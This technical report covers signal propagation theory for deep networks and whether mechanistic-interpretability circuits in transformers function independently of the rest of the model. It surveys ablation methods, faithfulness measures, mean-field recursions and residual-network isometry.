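# Signal propagation in deep networks and whether a circuit can work on its own

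## Signals, circuits and what "self-contained" could mean

A deep neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. Signal propagation theory calculates how activations (the numbers passed between layers) grow, shrink or lose information as they cross many layers, mostly in networks whose weights are still random. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute. Its basic unit of study is the circuit, a small part of a network that carries out one computation, such as choosing the right name to complete a sentence. Researchers in the two fields seldom refer to each other's work, although a circuit is also a deep network, much thinner than the one it came from. Both fields are relevant to whether a circuit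 can work without the rest of its network, and the answer depends on what "work" and "without" mean.

### Layers and the Jacobian

A layer takes in a vector of activations x and outputs φ(Wx + b), where W is the weight matrix, b is a vector of constants (the biases) and φ is a function applied to each number separately. A common choice for φ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The signal at a layer is the vector that a given input to the network produces there. Both its size and its difference from the vectors of other inputs matter, because if a network maps every sentence to the same vector, that vector contains no information about which sentence went in, however large it is.

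The Jacobian measures how such differences travel. It is the matrix of derivatives that gives the change in each output number for a tiny change in each input number. For a single layer it equals DW, where D is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of φ. By the chain rule, a network of 50 layers has the input-output Jacobian

J = D₅₀W₅₀ ⋯ D₂W₂ D₁W₁.

The singular values of J are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks small changes in different directions. A change along a direction with singular value 1 keeps its length. If the singular value is 0.01, the change shrinks to 1% of its length.

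Gradients, the signals that adjust weights in training, pass backwards through the same product. According to *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (2017), they vanish or explode exponentially unless the mean squared singular value is of order 1. Dynamical isometry is a stronger condition, in which all the singular values are near 1. For example, if J stretches half of all directions by a factor of 1.41 and shrinks the other half to zero, the mean squared singular value is 1 but half the information is lost. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) adds that the end-to-end Jacobian can still shrink with depth, as a power law, when the mean for each layer approaches 1. A circuit depends on the few directions it uses, so an average over all directions is weak evidence about it.

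Most of these results describe random networks. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) notes in its literature review that trained networks often have a few large singular values that are well separated from the rest.

### The parts of a transformer

Modern language models are transformers, and circuit research mostly describes them in the terms of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and an embedding matrix turns each token into a vector. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum to which every later component adds its output. These components alternate between attention heads and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons). An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each position, it computes how much weight to give every position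 it has access to, takes a weighted sum of vectors derived from them, and adds the result to the stream. An MLP works on one position at a time, applying a matrix, a nonlinearity and a second matrix. At the end, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is the most probable next token.

The addition is a skip connection, so each block contributes the identity matrix plus its own derivative to the Jacobian. *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way* (2018) analyses this form. Zeroing one block's output leaves the identity, so the signal still passes through, whereas zeroing a layer in a plain chain stops it.

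Each component receives the stream after LayerNorm, which subtracts the vector's average, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned rescaling and shift. Elhage and colleagues show that every step except the division can be folded into the neighbouring weight matrices. The divisor, called the LayerNorm scale, depends on the entire vector at that position, so changing one component's output rescales the contributions of all the others, as *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out.

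### Circuits and how researchers test them

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace circuit research to Olah and colleagues (2020), who described networks as interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms. Later work on language models usually uses larger units. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, treat the model as a graph whose nodes are terms in the calculation, such as attention heads, and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is then a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, add that it should be the smallest such subgraph. Their circuits, in models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, contained on average between 0.7% and 3% of all edges, depending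 on the task.

To find out whether a circuit suffices, researchers ablate everything outside it, which means replacing the outputs of the other components. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set out the main choices:

- Zero ablation replaces an output with zero.
- Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of prompts.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the value the component takes on a different prompt.

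Every component of a transformer adds to the residual stream, so zero ablation is the same as deleting the component, and mean ablation is the same as replacing it with a fixed bias, as García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) explain in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*.

Setting a component's output to zero can itself cause damage, though, because later layers may have come to rely on its average output as a constant. Li and Janson distinguish between the damage from losing information about the prompt and the damage from a misleading replacement value, which they call spoofing. To isolate the first kind, they used gradient descent to find the constant that hurts the model least. For the median component, replacing the output with this constant did only 11% as much damage as zero ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation,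 so most of the damage from zeroing came from the choice of zero as the replacement.

The standard example of a circuit test is the indirect-object task, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues studied it in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one, which averaged 3.56. The circuit they found has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the last group copies the remaining name to the output. They then mean-ablated the heads outside the circuit, using averages over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

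That figure is a measure of faithfulness, the closeness with which a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. Many later tests draw their replacement values from a corrupted prompt. In the version of Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Mary gives the drink, so all the ablated parts push towards "John", and the circuit is faithful if the model still answers "Mary". Hanna and colleagues normalize the score as

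F = (c − b) / (m − b),

where m is the intact model's score, b the score when the whole model runs on the corrupted prompt, and c the circuit's score. With m = 3, b = −3 and c = 2.4, faithfulness is 0.9. How far such numbers depend on the choice of ablation is a live dispute.

### Four requirements

"Self-contained" can refer to at least four requirements on a circuit. This report separates them to sort the evidence in the works it cites, none of which makes this division.

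| Requirement | What the rest of the network supplies | LayerNorm scale |
|---|---|---|
| Works on constants with frozen normalization | Fixed values, and scales from an intact run | Recorded |
| Works on constants only | Fixed values | Recomputed |
| Works standalone | Nothing | Recomputed |
| Works standalone by the same computation | Nothing, and the circuit's inner steps must match those in the full model | Recomputed |

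The rows are ordered from most outside help to least. Passing a lower row's test does not guarantee passing those above it, since a circuit could in principle run alone and still fail against a background of averages that disrupts its computation.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a study of backup components in transformers, uses frozen normalization, which it calls "scale freeze". After an ablation, it reuses the divisors from the intact model. This is a good way to isolate one cause among several. But the divisors depend on the prompt, so the intact model has to run first, and every normalization adds some information from its full computation to the circuit.

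A circuit can run as a separate program if constants replace the missing components. García-Carrasco and colleagues removed components from GPT-2 small and stored their average outputs as biases. On the indirect-object task, removing only attention heads cut the parameter count (excluding embeddings) by 29% and left accuracy at 100%. Removing MLPs as well cut it by 72%, with accuracy at 96.5%. *Executable Decision Circuits of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2026) does the same for models that answer questions about images. One circuit, from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, used 16.9% of the language model's arithmetic and gave answer probabilities close to the original's. Both groups call such circuits standalone. The word has a narrower meaning in the table, because the stored averages come from the missing components and the remaining layers may need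 them.

Zero ablation, which removes the averages too, is much harsher. On an acronym-completion task, García-Carrasco and colleagues could remove about 20% of the model by zero ablation before accuracy collapsed, but when they substituted averages they could remove 33% and keep perfect accuracy on the validation set. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports accuracy below 0.4% in Pythia models (an open family of language models) with 410 million parameters or more, after zero ablation of the 71–95% of edges outside the circuit. The result can depend on what counts as "outside", since the same models kept 35–90% accuracy when the ablation removed whole components and so spared unselected edges leaving the retained components.

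A circuit can still work when the weights outside it are deleted, at least if its function is simple. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched for sets of weights that predict the next token from the current token alone when all other weights, except the embeddings and learned LayerNorm parameters, are set to zero. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings were enough. The subnetwork's token-by-token losses correlated at 0.959 with those of a table of word pairs. However, the search selected weights specifically to work under this condition, and the task needs no information from earlier words, so the result does not carry over to a circuit with many dependent steps.

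A circuit's correct answers do not show how it reached them. García-Carrasco and colleagues' model was 96.5% accurate but contained only about 36% of the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Some of the missing heads probably contributed little, and averages could replace others. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, argue more generally that different circuits can preserve the same behaviour. The test in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) scores agreement with the intact model's answers on unseen prompts, so by design it lets alternative circuits pass. Full models with the same ability can also differ internally. In *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), six models with the GPT-2 small architecture solved the indirect-object task with 98.9% to 99.8% accuracy, but the smallest set of heads that carried the relevant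 variable had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other models.

Showing that a circuit performs the same computation as the full model requires comparing their inner workings. Shijo and colleagues did this by applying the same interventions to both. Replacing the activity at the fixed instruction text with averages changed 9–14% of the full models' decisions and none of the circuits', which already lacked most of that activity. Blocking the late flow of information from the question to the answer position changed 15–41% of decisions in the full models and 33–72% in the circuits. The circuits used a route that exists in the full models but depended on it more, perhaps because the alternatives were gone.

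A circuit can also be repaired, either by multiplying the surviving weights by a constant to restore the signal's size or by training them further. Success then shows that the remaining structure can support the task, but not that the original weights already performed it. Shijo and colleagues exclude weight updates from their comparisons because updating mixes extraction with adaptation. Li and Janson's method is a borderline case because it leaves the weights unchanged but uses gradient descent to fit constants that adjust the background to the circuit.

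Most circuit tests do not meet the standalone requirement because they keep parts of the model outside the circuit in place. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on MLPs, LayerNorm or embeddings, and when they knocked out all MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The 26 heads are therefore a circuit within a working model. The corrupted-prompt test relies even more on the rest of the network, which has to run in full on the second prompt. What it adds to the residual stream keeps the input to each LayerNorm at roughly its usual size. Because the second prompt shares most of its words with the first, the rest of the network can also still convey the grammar of the sentence and the positions of the names. Hanna and colleagues call circuits sufficient based on such tests. Chang and Bergen object that experiments inside a full model cannot establish sufficiency,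 because the circuit may rely on operations performed elsewhere. Their objection holds for a standalone circuit, though Hanna and colleagues have a case under the weaker requirements.

### Why depth matters

Small changes at each layer compound with depth. If each layer preserves 90% of the difference between two prompts, 28% remains after 12 layers and 0.5% after 50. If each layer preserves 99%, 61% remains after 50 layers. If each layer instead multiplies the difference by 1.1, it is 117 times larger after 50 layers.

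Errors accumulate in a similar way. Suppose that removing the rest of a network adds an error of 1% of the signal's size at each of 50 layers, always in the same direction. If later layers pass errors on unchanged, the total is 50%. If each layer shrinks them by a tenth, the total levels off near 10%, and if each layer enlarges them by a tenth, it grows to more than eleven times the size of the signal. This calculation assumes a plain chain of layers, and skip connections and normalization would alter it. Still, it is a reason for caution about evidence from GPT-2 small, where errors have only 12 layers in which to accumulate. How much each layer shrinks or enlarges errors also depends on the weights, so deleting most of them changes that factor, by an amount that mean-field theory can calculate for random networks.

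## Theory of random networks without skip connections

Mean-field theory calculates how signals behave on average in very wide networks with random weights. Each neuron in such a network adds up so many independent terms that the individual weights hardly matter, and the signals' behavior depends mostly on the variance of the weights and the variance of the biases. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) derived the two central equations, which describe how the size of a signal and the similarity of two signals change from layer to layer. Both equations assume that each layer receives only the output of the layer before it.

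### The size of a signal

Let hᵢ be the value at neuron i just before the nonlinearity φ. It is a weighted sum over the N neurons of the layer below, plus a bias:

hᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φ(hⱼ) + bᵢ,

where the hⱼ on the right belong to the layer below. Poole and colleagues draw each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ_w²/N, and each bias from one with mean 0 and variance σ_b². Dividing by N keeps the sum at the same size however wide the layer is.

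Now square hᵢ and average over the random draws. Products of two different weights average to zero, which leaves N terms of the form (σ_w²/N) φ(hⱼ)², plus σ_b². So the mean square of hᵢ is σ_w² times the average of φ(hⱼ)² over the layer below, plus σ_b². In a wide layer the hⱼ are themselves sums of many independent terms, and their values therefore follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and some variance q. An average over neurons then equals an average over a normal variable, and the recursion closes:

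q(l) = σ_w² E[φ(√q(l−1) · z)²] + σ_b².

Here q(l) is the mean square at layer l, z is a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1, and E is the average over z.

For tanh, a function that maps every number into the range from −1 to 1, this recursion settles at a fixed value q∗. Without biases, and with σ_w below 1, q∗ is zero and every signal shrinks toward it. With σ_w above 1, small signals grow and large ones shrink until both reach the same nonzero size. Biases of any size also keep q∗ above zero, because every layer adds its own. Poole and colleagues found that signals often come close to q∗ within four layers, and that individual simulated networks with 1,000 neurons per layer follow the equation closely. After those few layers, signals from different inputs are about the same size and can be told apart only by their direction.

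### The difference between two signals

Two inputs a and b pass through the same weights and receive the same biases. The steps above, applied to the product of their values instead of the square of one, give

q_ab(l) = σ_w² E[φ(u_a) φ(u_b)] + σ_b²,

where u_a and u_b are normal variables with variance q∗ and correlation c(l−1). Dividing by q∗ gives the new correlation c(l). A correlation of 1 means that the two signals are the same vector, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. If c is 1 at one layer, u_a and u_b coincide, the equation reduces to the one for size, and c stays at 1. Identical signals remain identical.

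Signals that are nearly identical may converge or separate. Suppose they differ by a small amount dⱼ at neuron j. The nonlinearity multiplies this difference by its slope φ′(hⱼ), and the random weights then mix the results, so the mean squared difference at the next layer is the old one times

χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q∗ · z)²].

χ₁ is also the slope of the correlation recursion at c = 1. Two vectors with mean square q∗ and correlation c have a mean squared difference of 2q∗(1 − c), so multiplying this difference by χ₁ also multiplies 1 − c by χ₁.

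If χ₁ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, and all inputs converge on one vector. If χ₁ is above 1, it is in the chaotic phase, and even nearly identical inputs separate until their correlation reaches a fixed value c∗ below 1. The shared biases make signals more similar, while the weights and the nonlinearity make them less similar. With very large weights, c∗ falls to about 0, so any two inputs end up nearly uncorrelated. Correlations typically take about 20 layers to settle, longer than signal sizes do.

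The edge of chaos is the set of values of σ_w and σ_b at which χ₁ = 1. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (Tamai, Okubo and colleagues, 2025) gives σ_w ≈ 1.396 for tanh networks with σ_b = 0.3. Poole and colleagues passed a circle of inputs through random networks in both phases. In the ordered phase, the circle contracted towards a point. In the chaotic phase, its length grew exponentially with depth and it became more and more tangled, which Poole and colleagues interpret as a source of the complex functions that deep networks can compute.

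### Depth scales, gradients and training

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, turned these recursions into distances. Close to their fixed values, both the size and the correlation approach them exponentially, and the depth scale is the number of layers over which the remaining deviation falls by a factor of e (about 2.7). The correlation has the depth scale ξ_c, which in the ordered phase is

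ξ_c = −1 / ln χ₁.

With χ₁ = 0.9 this gives about 9.5 layers. After 50 layers, the mean square of a small difference falls to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of its original value, and its length falls to the square root of that, about 7%.

The size of a signal has its own depth scale, ξ_q, which stays short everywhere for tanh because an additional negative term in its formula speeds up the decay. By contrast, ξ_c becomes infinite at the edge of chaos. In the chaotic phase ξ_c is finite again, but there it measures the depth over which information about how similar two inputs originally were fades. Tiny differences grow only until the correlation reaches c∗, after which similar and dissimilar pairs of inputs look alike.

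Tamai and colleagues show that at the edge of chaos, where the depth scale is infinite, 1 − c still falls with depth. It falls roughly as 1/(κl) at layer l, where κ is about 0.23 for the tanh network above. By layer 50, two inputs that began far apart have a correlation of about 0.9. A difference that starts well below 1/(κl) is almost unchanged at layer l.

Gradients follow nearly the same rule in reverse. In layers of equal width, the mean squared gradient is multiplied by χ₁ for each layer it crosses backward, so it vanishes in the ordered phase and explodes in the chaotic phase. To derive this, Schoenholz and colleagues had to assume that the weights used in the backward pass are independent of those used in the forward pass, although they are the same weights. In random networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons, gradients still grew or shrank exponentially at close to the predicted rates.

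Schoenholz and colleagues then tested whether the depth scale limits training. They trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), varying the weight variance, the training time and the optimizer. Networks trained when their depth was no more than about 6ξ_c, which is about 57 layers for χ₁ = 0.9. At six depth scales, only e⁻⁶, or 0.25%, of the deviation in correlation is left, but they do not explain why the limit falls there. Even slight dropout (random silencing of neurons during training) removes the critical point and makes ξ_c finite at every setting.

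### From the average to the whole Jacobian

χ₁ is also the mean squared singular value of one layer's Jacobian, and for L layers the mean is χ₁ᴸ. At the edge of chaos it equals 1 at any depth. This says little about any single direction, because repeated multiplication favours extremes. Suppose that a layer multiplies the square of a difference by 1.5 or by 0.5 with equal chance. The average factor is 1, yet a difference that meets each factor 25 times in 50 layers ends with less than 0.1% of its original square. A few lucky ones grow enormously and hold the average up.

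*Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, by Jeffrey Pennington and two colleagues, calculates the full distribution of singular values for wide random networks. With normally distributed (Gaussian) weights and no nonlinearity, the variance of the squared singular values equals the depth L, and the largest of them is close to eL. Orthogonal weight matrices avoid this because they, and any product of them, rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length.

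This advantage depends on the nonlinearity. ReLU has slope 0 at half of the neurons and slope 1 at the rest, so χ₁ = σ_w²/2 and the weights need σ_w² = 2 to reach the edge. With orthogonal weights, one such layer has the same Jacobian as the earlier example, which deletes half of all directions and stretches the rest by √2. The next layer again sets half of its neurons' values to zero and stretches the rest, so the spread of singular values grows with each layer.

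The other case is hard tanh, a version of tanh made of straight lines, with slope 1 between −1 and 1 and slope 0 outside. If the signal is small, most neurons stay in the middle range. Let s be the share that do. With orthogonal weights at the edge of chaos, the variance of the squared singular values is L(1 − s)/s. Bringing s to about 1 − 1/L keeps the spread modest, and a still smaller signal brings the network as close to isometry as one likes. ReLU has no such setting, because shrinking its input leaves the same half of the neurons switched off. The formulas give these values for 50 layers at χ₁ = 1:

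| Network | Variance of squared singular values | Largest stretch of any direction |
|---|---|---|
| No nonlinearity, orthogonal weights | 0 | 1 |
| No nonlinearity, Gaussian weights | 50 | 11.7 |
| ReLU, orthogonal weights | 50 | 11.6 |
| ReLU, Gaussian weights | 100 | 16.5 |
| Hard tanh, orthogonal weights, s = 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Isometry limits a network's nonlinearity at initialization, since a hard-tanh network with 98% of its neurons in the linear range is close to a linear function. But when Pennington and colleagues trained 200-layer networks on CIFAR-10, all initialized at χ₁ = 1, tanh networks with orthogonal weights and small signals learned several orders of magnitude faster than ReLU networks. The isometry persisted for some time into training, and the networks that kept it best had started with a small nonzero q∗, slightly away from perfect isometry.

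### Shrinkage and loss of information

A signal can become very small without becoming any less informative. ReLU networks without biases show this exactly, because ReLU commutes with scaling: doubling its input doubles its output. Philipp and Carbonell (2018), in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient*, mention in passing that scale factors travel forward through plain ReLU networks for this reason. Take σ_w² = 1.8, so that χ₁ = 0.9. The size recursion for ReLU is

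q(l) = (σ_w²/2) q(l−1) + σ_b²,

and without biases q also falls by a tenth per layer. After 50 layers the signal and the differences within it have both dropped to 0.5% in mean square, and their ratio has not moved. Multiplying the output by 13.9 restores precisely what the same network would have produced with its weights scaled up to σ_w² = 2. By the value of χ₁ alone this network looks ordered, although its inputs do not converge any faster than at the edge.

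With biases added (σ_b² = 0.1) and the same weights, q settles at 1, and a small difference between two inputs still falls to 0.5% in mean square by layer 50. But almost all of the signal at that layer now comes from the biases and is the same for every input. Multiplying the output enlarges this shared part along with the difference, so a single multiplication no longer repairs the signal.

Subtracting the part that the signals share can still recover the difference between them. Philipp (2021), in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient A Practical Guide to Neural Architecture Design*, trained strongly ordered networks this way. He corrected for the bias in the output and in the training procedure, and used enough floating-point precision to preserve the tiny differences. Some of these networks also generalized to new data. Biases therefore hide a difference but don't necessarily destroy it. The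 difference is lost when it becomes too small for the resolution of whatever has to read it. The number format bfloat16, common in language models, rounds each number by up to about 0.4%. At χ₁ = 0.9, a difference that began as large as the signal would shrink to that level after about 105 layers. Noise also limits how small a difference can be and still be detected, and this limit is usually higher than the one set by rounding.

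A small difference also loses some of its influence on the computation before it reaches that floor. It rarely changes which ReLU neurons are on, so the later layers act on it almost linearly, and a step that depends on switching a neuron may not happen. Tanh networks without biases have a related problem when σ_w is below 1, because the signal soon becomes so small that tanh is almost linear. Rescaling the output then recovers a nearly linear function of the input, without the nonlinear computation that the same layers would have performed on a larger signal.

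Saturation shrinks or erases differences between inputs. Tanh maps 3 to 0.995 and 4 to 0.999, which reduces a difference of 1 to 0.004. A ReLU neuron that is off for both inputs, or a hard-tanh neuron that is beyond its range on the same side for both, erases the difference completely, and rescaling can't restore it. Averages over inputs can hide this damage. Philipp calculates that in tanh networks of fixed width with growing weights, the gradient goes to nearly zero for most inputs but becomes so large for a few that its mean square explodes.

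Even in a ReLU network without biases, tuned to σ_w² = 2, the angles between signals from different inputs slowly shrink toward zero as depth increases, and scaling cannot restore them. This happens because ReLU outputs are never negative, so all signals share a positive component. Philipp and Carbonell measured the effect as a decline in the variance of the outputs across inputs, in networks whose gradients stayed stable.

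### How well these quantities predict training

Philipp and Carbonell proposed the nonlinearity coefficient (NLC) as a better predictor than gradients, correlations or the depth scale. It is

NLC = √( E[tr(J C_x Jᵀ)] / tr(C_f) ),

where J is the input-output Jacobian, C_x and C_f are the covariance matrices of the inputs and outputs over the data, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the average runs over inputs. The numerator is how much the output would vary if the network behaved everywhere as its slope at one point suggests. The denominator is how much it does vary. A linear function has an NLC of 1, and a large value means that the slope at one input is a poor guide even a short distance away. Rescaling the inputs or adding a constant to them does not affect the coefficient if the network's first step removes such changes anyway.

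They computed the NLC before training in 750 random fully connected architectures, and trained each architecture with 40 learning rates. The networks with the lowest test errors had an initial NLC between about 1 and 3. Their results on trainability contradict the earlier work. Several networks with a very high NLC, which are extremely sensitive to their inputs, reached zero or near-zero training error, though they needed 64-bit arithmetic and tiny learning rates, in one case 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. These networks were useless beyond their training examples, because tiny changes to the test inputs changed most of their predictions.

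Schoenholz and colleagues had searched learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻². Their limit of six depth scales is therefore a good description of ordinary training, but not of what is possible. The explanation of both failures also changes. An over-sensitive network can memorize its training data but cannot produce similar outputs for similar inputs, while an ordered network still preserves the differences between inputs, but in a form that ordinary training does not pick up.

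Other objections concern the depth scale itself, which describes the approach to a limit at infinite depth. A network can lie exactly at the edge of chaos and still lose most of the correlation structure in its first few layers. Philipp and Carbonell constructed an example with a sawtooth-shaped nonlinearity that fails at a depth of two. Conversely, networks with SELU, an activation function designed to keep activations at a stable size, are formally chaotic, but Philipp calculates that their NLC grows by only about 3.5% per layer and reaches 5.6 at 50 layers. He adds that correlation is easy to manipulate. Adding the same vector to every input raises all correlations, but a network that subtracts averages at its first step learns exactly as before. He concludes that "signal propagation" has no agreed definition and that preserving correlation has no general meaning.

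That criticism is right about correlation, which mixes a component the signals share with the differences that matter. It applies less to a measure that compares the squared difference between two particular signals with the noise and rounding error at the point where a later layer uses that difference.

*Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025) agrees that being near the edge of chaos does not guarantee trainability. Tamai and colleagues conclude that tuning to the edge is necessary but not sufficient for the best generalization in deep networks, because the product of κ and the depth also has to be right. Philipp disputes that this tuning is necessary and prefers mildly chaotic networks. They disagree less than it seems, because how close to the edge a network has to be depends on its depth, and a SELU network is close enough for 50 layers.

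### From random networks to circuits

None of these works discusses circuits, so any step from the theory to circuits is an inference. The main obstacle to that step is that χ₁ is an average over all directions. Suppose each layer has 1,000 neurons and behaves like a random layer with χ₁ = 0.9, except that training has created one direction that every layer passes on at full length. After 50 layers the mean squared singular value is about 0.6%, of which the special direction contributes 0.1 percentage points. The average is as low as in a network where all signals fade, even though a signal along the special direction keeps its full length. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* notes that trained networks often have a few singular values far above the rest. The theory therefore cannot rule out a trained path of this kind, with or without the rest of the network around it.

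Width is a second obstacle. The derivation needs many independent terms at every neuron, and a circuit may leave only a handful. Tamai and colleagues examined random tanh networks of finite width and found that in narrow ones small differences always shrink, whatever the weight variance, so the chaotic phase disappears. At the setting that would be critical for infinite width, they describe the decay by

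dρ/dl = −(μ/n)ρ − κρ²,

where ρ is 1 − c, n is the width and μ is about 0.66 for the tanh network with σ_b = 0.3. The first term is the cost of finite width. Over 50 layers it removes about 8% of ρ at a width of 400 and nearly half at a width of 50. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) is a recent addition to the work on such corrections. For a circuit, this means that a narrow chain of random connections is a worse carrier than a wide one with the same weight statistics. A trained circuit is not random, but it has to owe its success to particular weights, with less help from averaging.

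The theory is more directly useful for working out what happens when the background is deleted. The slopes φ′ in the formula for χ₁ depend on q∗, the total activity at a layer, and most of that activity can come from neurons and weights outside the circuit. In a hard-tanh layer with q = 1, about 68% of neurons are in the linear range. If deleting the background lowers q to 0.1, more than 99% are. For a circuit signal spread over many such neurons, with its weights unchanged, each layer then multiplies the mean square by a factor about 46% larger than in the full network. After ten layers, the signal's mean square is about 45 times what it would be in the full network, unless saturation stops the growth first.

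In a random ReLU network without biases, half the neurons are active on average, however small the signal becomes. But a particular neuron may need background input to stay above zero. Without that input, it outputs zero and stops passing on its signal. Deleting connections also lowers the effective σ_w², which weakens any signal that was spread over the deleted weights.

Poole and colleagues suggest using random networks as a null model, a baseline for judging trained ones. Compared with this baseline, a circuit that preserves its signal needs more explanation when it spans more layers. At χ₁ = 0.9, 12 layers are little more than one depth scale, so it needs little special explanation if the signal survives in a short circuit working alone. Fifty layers are more than five depth scales, and a circuit that delivered its signal across them at full strength would need weights arranged for that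 purpose.

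## Theory of skip connections, normalization and attention

Skip connections remove most of that burden because they pass a signal on unchanged whatever the block's weights are. A circuit therefore doesn't need specially arranged weights to carry its signal through layers where it does nothing. But every block adds its output to the same running sum, which grows with depth, and normalization divides everything in that sum by one shared number.

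### How the recursion changes

Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, worked out the mean-field equations for fully connected networks with skip connections. A block in their full version applies random weights W and biases b, the nonlinearity φ, a second random matrix V and second biases a, and adds the result to its input:

x(l) = x(l−1) + V φ(W x(l−1) + b) + a.

Let m be the mean square of x. Averaging over the random weights removes the cross terms, as it does in a plain network, and leaves

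m(l) = m(l−1) + σ_v² E[φ(√q · z)²] + σ_a², where q = σ_w² m(l−1) + σ_b².

With a skip connection, the block's contribution is added to the old size instead of replacing it as in a plain network. If a block outputs nothing, both added terms are zero and the signal passes at full strength; otherwise m grows.

How fast m grows depends on φ. The outputs of tanh lie between −1 and 1, so each block adds at most σ_v² + σ_a², and m grows in proportion to depth. ReLU has no upper bound, and each ReLU block multiplies m by 1 + σ_v²σ_w²/2 if biases are ignored. When both variances are 1, this factor is 1.5, so 50 blocks multiply m by about 640 million. In Yang and Schoenholz's simulations, which used somewhat larger weights, ReLU networks overflowed the computer's number format after about 100 layers.

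Gradients follow a similar rule. Crossing one block backward multiplies the mean squared gradient by

1 + σ_v²σ_w² E[φ′(√q · z)²].

The second term is the counterpart of χ₁. The 1 comes from the skip connection and prevents gradients from vanishing on average, but they can still explode, and in ReLU networks they grow exponentially with depth. In tanh networks, the growing stream pushes more and more neurons into saturation, where their slopes are small, so the logarithm of the gradient grows only as the square root of depth. Making a tanh network of this kind four times deeper therefore doubles that logarithm, whereas in a chaotic plain network it would quadruple.

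### Near the edge of chaos without tuning

In a plain network, information about how similar two inputs were decays exponentially with depth unless the weights are at the edge of chaos. Yang and Schoenholz proved that in residual networks with tanh or ReLU the decay is only polynomial, at any positive weight variance. With tanh and no output biases, the cosine similarity of two inputs tends to zero, but roughly as l^(−0.36) at depth l, so doubling the depth reduces it by about 22%.

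With tanh, the cosine similarity of two inputs changes slowly because by layer l the stream already holds about l contributions of similar size, so one more changes the similarity by at most about 1/l. This explanation does not apply to ReLU blocks, which keep adding a constant fraction of the total. With ReLU, two signals become parallel, and 1 minus their cosine similarity falls as 1/l². The distance between them still grows exponentially, but the signals themselves grow even faster.

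Yang and Schoenholz trained grids of networks on MNIST to test whether the angle or the distance between inputs matters. For ReLU networks, the best starting weights separated inputs by the largest distance possible without causing overflow. For tanh networks, the amount of gradient growth determined performance. Cosine similarity did not predict performance in either case, which fits Philipp's complaint that preserving correlation has no general meaning. However, Yang and Schoenholz's networks had no normalization. A layer that divides each signal by its length removes the growth in distance but preserves the angle.

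The experiments also showed that the best weight variance σ_w² depends on depth. For tanh networks, the largest σ_w² that still gave the best accuracy was inversely proportional to the number of layers L.

### Multiplying blocks by 1/√L

Dividing each block's output by √L builds this dependence on depth into the architecture. A ReLU block with both variances at 1 then multiplies the mean square by 1 + 0.5/L instead of 1.5. Over 50 blocks, the mean square grows by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64. This factor approaches e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 as the network gets deeper, so the total growth barely depends on depth.

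The same scaling controls the whole Jacobian. *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way* derives the distribution of its singular values for very wide and deep networks whose weight variance is proportional to 1/L. The distribution has the same form for every activation function φ and depends on a single parameter c, which is the average over layers of σ_w² times the mean squared slope of φ. For ReLU, c is σ_w²/2. The formula implies that the squared singular values have mean e^c and variance 2c·e^(2c), and neither expression contains L. The variance is about 0.24 at c = 0.1 and 2.7 at c = 0.5, compared with 100 for a plain 50-layer ReLU network with Gaussian weights. Simulations with 500 neurons per layer already matched the theory at 10 layers.

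Plain networks need orthogonal weights and a tanh-like nonlinearity to come close to isometry, while residual networks only need blocks with small outputs. If the blocks output zero at the start of training, the isometry is perfect. But a residual network whose blocks all have small outputs is also close to the identity function, so this condition again limits how much a random network computes.

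### Is a path an independent unit?

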